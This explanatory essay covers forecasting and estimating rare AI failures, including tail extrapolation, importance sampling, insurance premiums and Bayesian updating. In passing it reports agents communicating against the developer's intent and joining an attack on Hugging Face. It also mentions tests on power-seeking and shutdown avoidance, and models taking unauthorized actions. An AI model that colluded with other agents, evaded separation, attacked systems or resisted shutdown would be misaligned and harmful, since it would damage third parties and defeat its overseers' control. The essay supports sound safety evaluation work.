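A test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times.

The chance that a single answer to a given query shows some behavior is the query's elicitation probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Their method estimates the elicitation probability p of every test query and converts it into a score:

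ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. The method then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Among n queries in real use, the riskiest should be roughly the one-in-n query. Setting S to 1/n gives its score as −(ln n + b)/a, which the forecaster converts back into a probability.

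The straight line is an assumption, but it is supported by extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The theory shows that the highest values from many different distributions become rarer in this way as they increase.

The line has a simple meaning. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log₁₀ p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest has one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast continues at that pace:

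| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The testers would probably have seen no failures, but they would forecast that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include a query that makes the model fail about once in every 60 tries.

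Small risks can also add up across many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behavior, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well, and found that it could be high even when every individual probability was low.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

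The average error over all these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts erred more often on the safe side, and only 34% were too low.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

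They also tested multiple-choice questions on matters such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 100,000 different sets of instructions for the model. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely of the two, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model they attack.

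In a follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real WildChat user messages labeled toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which is the dangerous direction. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, so no fixed correction would have helped in both cases.

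Schwarzer and Niekum describe three ways the method can go wrong. Chance determines which queries are in the test, so the forecast is noisy even if the true scores follow a straight line. If the scores follow a curve, the forecast is too high or too low, depending on which way the curve bends. And if the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of query, the forecast is too low. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of including one, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance.

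Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits it. In a game where the model had to guard a password, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, though they had designed the game so that the original forecast would usually fail. An early version of the training also made the forecast more accurate, but it raised the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks changes that would make the forecast more accurate by raising the risk.

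Angell and colleagues got better results with 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to forecast the risk in the other 70%. This was a much easier problem because the simulated deployment was little more than twice the size of the test, and different wordings of the same request could appear in both.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Testers can also look for rare failures directly by oversampling the conversations most likely to contain them. They then have to correct the result, because the sample no longer resembles real use.

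Suppose 1% of conversations give the model control of live systems. It fails in one in 10,000 of those and almost never in the rest, so the overall rate is one in a million. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would probably contain no failures. If testers draw half of the sample from the risky 1%, they can expect ten. Ten failures in 200,000 looks like 50 per million, so the testers weight the rate in each group by the group's share of real conversations:

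Overall rate = 0.01 × (10/100,000) + 0.99 × (0/100,000) = 1 per million

This is stratified sampling with reweighting, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future deployment simulations. Its weakness is the second term, because the method gives precise estimates only where the testers expected trouble. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 30 per million among the supposedly safe 99%, which would make the overall rate about 30 times the estimate.

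Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual cases, weighting each failure by P/Q, where P is how often the case occurs in real use and Q is how often it occurs in the test. To measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million, testers would need about 10 million random samples. Kim and colleagues used a program that learned which versions of a problem caused errors and concentrated on those. It needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling. However, they reported results only for problems on which a model had failed often enough to measure, so the reduction may not apply to a failure that nobody has seen.

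Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, then reweighted them to match the original. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators rarely have for frontier models.

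Reweighting goes wrong if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that failures that are too rare in the unsafe version's sample get enormous weights, so the estimate becomes erratic or collapses. A reader of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gave an example. If the unsafe version tends to call people "numbskull," while the original can also call them "buffoon," the sample will be full of insults, but the estimate may still miss most of those that real users would see.

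Newer methods don't need an unsafe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort toward half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, six steps with a one-in-ten chance each make a one-in-a-million event. They tested this only on very small models, for which they already knew the true probabilities. Both methods depend on signs that a failure is getting closer, so they would work poorly for failures that give no warning.

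### When many agents act together

These methods all sample single answers or conversations, so they miss failures that don't occur within one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a July 2026 evaluation, although the company had meant to keep them apart. It also reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone.

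The attack depended on contact between agents, so testers could have run a billion separate conversations without seeing it. For failures of this kind, one trial is a run of the whole group. If testers complete 30 runs of 1,000 agents each without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/30, or 10% per run. Treating the agents as 30,000 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.01%, a thousand times too low.

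### From a probability to a premium

An insurer with no history of claims has to set a price from estimates like these. The basic formula is

Premium = probability of a loss × size of the loss + loading

The loading covers expenses, profit and uncertainty. Suppose a company's agents will carry out 20,000 tasks next year, a severe failure would cost $10 million, and a test of a million similar tasks found no failures:

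| Method | Failures per million tasks | Chance of a failure in the year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys smoothing | 0.5 | 1% | $100,000 |
| Laplace smoothing | 1 | 2% | $200,000 |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3 | 6% | $600,000 |

The same perfect test record therefore supports expected losses that differ by a factor of six.

Uncertainty about the probability of a claim doesn't by itself justify a loading on a single policy. If the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the insurer faces the same odds as with a known chance of 2%. The uncertainty does matter when the insurer sells 1,000 such policies, because any error in the estimated chance applies to all of them. With a known chance of 2% and independent claims, the insurer expects 20 claims, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If the chance could be 1% or 3%, it still expects 20, but the standard deviation rises to 10.9.

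A flaw in a model that all the customers use would be worse. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 customers claim in the same year and a 98% chance that none do. The expected loss is still $200,000 per policy, but the insurer needs about $10 billion available to pay the claims. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, their return adds about $490,000 to each premium, for a total of $690,000. If claims were independent and each customer's chance of claiming were known to be 2%, about $90 million beyond the expected losses would cover the claims in all but the worst 2% of years, adding only $4,500 to each premium.

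For the largest disasters, a premium based on the insurer's own expected loss would understate the harm to everyone else, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns. For example, experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and such an epidemic could do more damage than any insurer could pay for.

### Overpriced or just cautious?

The insurer estimates a 2% chance that the model will cause a $10 million loss. The $690,000 premium, read like a betting price, would imply a 6.9% chance. The difference is not mispricing if it pays for capital that the insurer needs.

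One way to check is to compare premiums under different policy terms. If the insurer limits its total payments to $1 billion, it needs about a tenth as much capital, so the part of the premium that covers the cost of capital should fall by about 90%. If the premium hardly changes, the insurer may be charging more because it dislikes unfamiliar risks or has too few competitors.

The claims record is a poor check on whether an insurer is charging the right price. If the chance of a shared failure is 2% a year, there is about an even chance of going 34 years without one. For most of that time, an insurer that charged far too little would seem to have judged the risk better than one that charged the right price.

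One problem with scoring these forecasts is that common scores penalize overestimates of rare events more heavily than underestimates. For a very unlikely event, a forecast that is ten times too high adds 100 times as much to the expected Brier score as one that is ten times too low. With the log score, the overestimate adds about five times as much. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that lets evaluators choose which error to penalize more. At one setting, it penalizes a tenfold underestimate about five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate.

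The relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates can change which method looks best. When the penalties were about equal, Parulekar and Liu's method beat its strongest rival on two of three small models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, the rival could score better because it tended to guess too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that cautious auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer such a method.

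Forecasters score best when their estimates are exactly right, so they have no scoring incentive to build caution into the probability itself. If they do, later users can't tell how much caution a number already includes. If a tester, an insurer and a regulator each triple the figure they receive to be safe, 2% becomes 54%.

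## Updating the forecast as evidence arrives

A forecast made before release starts to go out of date as soon as people use the model. Test results, user complaints and news stories arrive over the following weeks, and some of them contain almost no new information. The forecaster has to decide how far each one should move the estimate.

| Evidence | Usual timing | Most useful for | Main weakness |
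|---|---|---|---|
| Rumors and developers' hints | Weeks before release | Launch dates, new abilities | Somebody chose what to reveal |
| System card | Release day | Rates of known kinds of misbehavior | The developer is testing its own product |
| Independent tests | Release day to months later | Checking the developer's figures | Short access, few cases, sometimes a different version |
| First weeks of use | Days to weeks after release | Ordinary behavior | Early users aren't typical |
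| Incident reports | Any time after release | Failures nobody had thought of | No count of the tasks that went well |

Later evidence isn't always better. Ten reports of deleted files suggest a much higher rate of deletion if the model has done 10,000 tasks than if it has done 10 million, and usually only the developer knows how many it has done.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of a revision. The forecaster multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) to the hypothesis that a new model misbehaves more than its predecessor. An outside test then gives a result that is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability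 of about 43%.

Suppose a test result triples the odds of a behavior, raising the forecast from 20% to 43%. The developer then quotes the test in its system card, and a news site writes about the card. A forecaster who treats the test report, the system card and the news story as separate evidence triples the odds three times and ends at 87%. The forecast should stay at 43%, because all three documents describe the same test.

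Partial overlap is harder to spot. Two teams may run their own tests but use the same prompts or the same automated grader. Three equally precise tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent tests.

A group of forecasters can overreact to new evidence, even when each member is careful, if members raise their estimates because others have. Collecting everyone's estimates before sharing any of them avoids this.

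### Adding new cases to old ones

When the evidence is a count of failures, the standard method is the beta-binomial update. The forecaster writes the prior as a failures in n imaginary tasks. After K failures in N real tasks, the estimate is

(a + K) / (n + N)

Jeffreys smoothing is the special case with half a failure in one imaginary task. With a prior of 2 failures in 100, a clean run of 50 tasks lowers the estimate from 2% to 2/150, or 1.3%. Three failures in 50 raise it to 5/150, or 3.3%. Priors with the same average but less weight move much further:

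| Prior | Standard deviation of the rate | Typical change between models | After 0 in 50 | After 3 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 1.4 points | 1.5-fold | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 in 25 | 2.7 points | 2-fold | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.2 in 10 | 4.2 points | 2.4-fold | 0.3% | 5.3% |

The weight n should reflect how much rates differ among the models in the reference class. If their average is m and their standard deviation is s, then

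n = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

The third column of the table expresses that spread as the typical change from one model to the next, assuming the logarithms of the changes follow a bell curve.

The prior should carry far less weight than the predecessor's full record, which may cover millions of conversations, because even a very precise estimate of the old model's rate leaves the new model's rate highly uncertain. About half of the rates in Williams and colleagues' data changed at least 1.5-fold, so the formula gives the old record the weight of roughly two failures, regardless of its length. The prior is therefore equivalent to about 2 failures in 100 conversations for a rate of 2%, and about 2 in 100,000 for a rate of 0.002%.

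The top row therefore suits a successor that differs little from its predecessor. A new generation is likely to change more, so the forecaster should use a prior closer to the bottom row. The prior should also carry little weight for failures that require new powers to act, because it comes from only a few similar launches.

A light prior also has a drawback, because the first few cases shift the estimate a lot. One failure in the first ten tasks moves the estimate to 6% under the lightest prior in the table, but only to 2.7% under the heaviest.

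The method also assumes a constant failure rate, but misbehavior rates drift from week to week. One remedy is to multiply all earlier counts by 0.9 each week before adding new ones, so that the estimate depends mostly on the last ten weeks or so.

### Why people move too far or not far enough

Few forecasters work through the formula for every news story, and people who revise their forecasts without it tend to make the same kind of error. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is) and found that people respond mainly to strength.

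Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but nobody knows which side. The strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. That difference is three after four heads in five tosses, and four after 32 heads in 60. If either bias was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the coin favors heads is 93% in the first case and 97% in the second, but people find the first more convincing.

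Tversky's 1990 progress report, *Decision Under Conflict*, describes a study in which people predicted how someone they had just met would play a series of games. They were significantly overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. A reviewer who has spent an afternoon with a new model is in much the same position.

The same mistake can happen with failure counts. If a forecaster starts from 2 failures in 100 tasks, and one tester then reports 2 failures in 20 tasks while another reports 80 in 2,000, the first tester's 10% rate looks more alarming than the second's 4%. But taken separately, the first result should raise the estimate to 3.3% and the second should raise it to 3.9%.

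In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied how people judge whether something has changed. A computer drew balls from a mostly red urn and could switch permanently to a mostly blue one at any point. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched ten draws per trial and after each draw gave the probability that the switch had happened. They had enough information to calculate the right answer, because the screen showed the chance of a switch before each draw, from 2% to 20%, and the mix of colors in the urns, from 60:40 to 90:10.

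The subjects paid too much attention to the balls and too little to these settings. A model that Massey and Wu fitted to the answers implies that people treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4% and a 20% chance as about 10%. They acted as if a blue ball multiplied the odds of a switch by 2.1 when it should have multiplied them by 1.5, and by 5.6 when it should have multiplied them by 9. Feedback after every trial reduced the error early on but didn't remove it.

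People tend to overreact when change is rare and the evidence is noisy, and to underreact when change is common and the evidence is clear. This pattern is relative, though. When Massey and Wu compared revisions directly with Bayes' rule, people moved too little in 11 of 12 combinations of settings. In the combination with the noisiest evidence and rarest change, the median revision after a blue ball was 2.2 percentage points, when the correct revision was 5.6. With the clearest evidence and most frequent change, it was 11.6 when the correct revision was 23.1. The second shortfall is larger in points but smaller in proportion, so the evidence for overreaction in stable settings comes mostly from the fitted model.

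In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

Most evidence about a model in its launch week is weak, such as a screenshot of one spectacular failure. A doubled misbehavior rate across 50,000 tasks is less dramatic but justifies a much larger revision to the forecast.

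### Do small steps make forecasts better?

Forecasters often hear that they should make frequent, small revisions. The main evidence is *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), a study of 515 people's forecasts on 481 questions in the geopolitical tournament of 2011 to 2015. The questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, about as long as many questions on a new AI model would.

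The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, once they worked in teams, made about five and changed them by 11 points. The researchers' model predicts a Brier score of about 0.165 for someone who typically changes a forecast by 10 points and 0.195 for someone who typically changes it by 31, where lower is better and answering 50% scores 0.25. The model predicts an equally large difference between people who made 2.8 forecasts per question and those who made 1.1.

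People who revised their forecasts in small steps seem to have been more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often started no better than anyone else but ended with much better forecasts.

Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the average Brier score by only 0.3%. A forecaster with a poor starting estimate therefore gains nothing by revising it in small steps.

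The researchers also ran an experiment, giving an hour of training to about half of their forecasters, chosen at random. According to Scientific American, the trained group then revised more often, in smaller steps, and forecast more accurately. But the training also taught people to find base rates, which would improve their first forecasts and so leave less to revise. For an AI model, it is therefore sensible to put the effort into choosing a reference class before release, check the evidence often afterwards, and revise the forecast by a large amount when the evidence justifies it.

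### A test for restless forecasts

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to check whether a forecaster revises too much without knowing what the right revisions were. It compares the movement of forecasts with the reduction in their uncertainty. If a forecast goes from p to q in one step, its movement is (q − p)². The uncertainty in a forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty.

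The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus the uncertainty removed is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster can't expect tomorrow's probability to be higher or lower on average than today's, since anyone who did should revise today. Suppose we measure movement as the squared change in the probability, and the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p). Then a rational forecaster's movement equals, on average, the uncertainty removed. If movement exceeds the uncertainty removed over many questions, the forecaster keeps drifting back toward 50%.

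Consider a forecaster who gives a 30% chance that a developer will withdraw a new model within 90 days. An alarming test raises the forecast to 60%, a patch lowers it to 40%, and then the developer withdraws the model. The movement is

0.3² + 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.49

The uncertainty removed is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the forecast moved more than twice the average for that starting point.

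That doesn't prove anything about the forecaster. Someone who stayed at 30% until the withdrawal would have made a single jump of 70 points, and 0.7² is also 0.49. If 30% was right, that jump happens 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 0.09, so the average movement is 0.21. Under one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a single path that starts at 30% would need a movement of about 2.5 before anyone could reject rational updating at the usual 5% level. Low movement on a single path is never enough to reject it.

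The suggested minimum total movement for using the test is 3. Reaching that takes about 15 questions with starting forecasts near 30%. Questions about the same model count for less because one event can change the forecasts for all of them.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters from the same geopolitical tournament and found that movement in their forecasts exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the excess was only 4.6%, or 1.2% without very small trades.

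Both the 20% figure and Atanasov and colleagues' apparently contradictory finding that slightly larger revisions would have helped can be true if people forget old evidence when new evidence arrives. Their forecasts then swing back and forth too much and still end up less certain than they should be. Such forecasters can be well calibrated, so a calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem.

### How the LEAP panel changed its mind

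LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, provides a record of people revising forecasts about AI. In summer 2025 and between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists estimated how much AI will affect society by 2040. They used a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. That halved the gap between the two groups. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

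The averages moved in small steps, as good forecasters' estimates do, but about a quarter of the panelists moved by more than a whole level in nine months, and close to half of those moved down. Panelists may have disagreed about what the same nine months of AI news meant, or some may simply have answered a vague question differently the second time.

Nobody can yet tell whether a rise of 0.2 or 0.39 was too small, because the question won't resolve until 2040 and the movement test doesn't work on averages like these. Augenblick and Rabin show that an observer can't call a path of expected values irrational without also knowing how uncertain the forecaster was.

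A second question gives a better check. Panelists forecast the longest task that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, with almost eight months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

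The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours implied one doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run pace. The faster pace since 2023 would have given almost 6 hours. An expert who kept the seven-month pace but restarted from the May figure would have raised the forecast to about 6.6 hours. One model's result is noisy, so a smaller revision would have been reasonable, but keeping the forecast at 3.4 hours would not have been.

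In November METR reported that models completed tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. If the length they complete 80% of the time is about a quarter of that, it is close to 7 hours, though METR had changed its tasks by then. Massey and Wu's results suggest that people will make this kind of error, updating too little when a field is changing fast and the evidence is fairly clear. METR's figures are still only one series of measurements.

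### A working routine

Forecasters can avoid some of these errors by deciding before release what will make them revise. Good triggers are the system card, each independent test, every further 10,000 tasks with known outcomes, and any confirmed incident. A fixed date is also useful because it forces a review when nothing dramatic has happened, though the review may be late. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), one of the AI Futures Project's regular forecast revisions, was delayed because the team was busy with other publications. The team's forecasts had barely changed, but it felt somewhat more confident in them, and a change in confidence is also worth recording.

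Replacing the reference class should require stronger evidence than updating the estimate within it. A prior of 2 failures in 100 gives an 11% chance of three or more failures in the next 50 tasks, but only a 0.6% chance of six or more. Three failures therefore justify the ordinary update to 3.3%. Six suggest that the model doesn't belong in the class, and the forecaster should look for a better one before combining the new results with a prior. A team that tracks 20 independent kinds of misbehavior this way would see six or more failures in at least one of them by chance in about one launch in nine. The class also needs replacing if the developer adds new tools, or if the model fails in a way that no earlier model in the class did.

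The team should log every review, including those that change nothing. For the withdrawal question, the log might look like this:

| Day | Forecast | Reason | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Record of past launches | Reference class |
| 10 | 60% | Test finds unauthorized actions | Outside testers |
| 12 | 60% | Three news stories about the test | The same testers |
| 40 | 40% | Patch reduces unauthorized actions | Developer |
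| 75 | Resolved Yes | Developer withdraws the model | Developer |

The last column guards against double counting, since the entry for day 12 shows at a glance that the news stories contained nothing new.

After the question resolves, the team compares its revised forecasts with its first forecast of 30%, left unchanged. Averaged over the 75 days, the revised forecasts have a Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the unchanged one. If the developer had kept the model on sale for all 90 days, the revised forecasts would have scored 0.22 and the unchanged one 0.09. A team needs many such questions to learn whether its revisions help. If they don't, it should make fewer or smaller revisions.

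After release, Williams and colleagues check three things about their forecasts of misbehavior rates: whether they left out any important kind of misbehavior, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each predicted rate was to the actual one. Without the first check, omitting a kind of misbehavior would not lower a forecaster's score.

The last step is to publish the misses along with the successes, as Williams and colleagues did with their calculator hacking forecast. Before release, a developer should commit to a list of questions and a publication date. Otherwise it can wait for the results and leave out the questions it got wrong.
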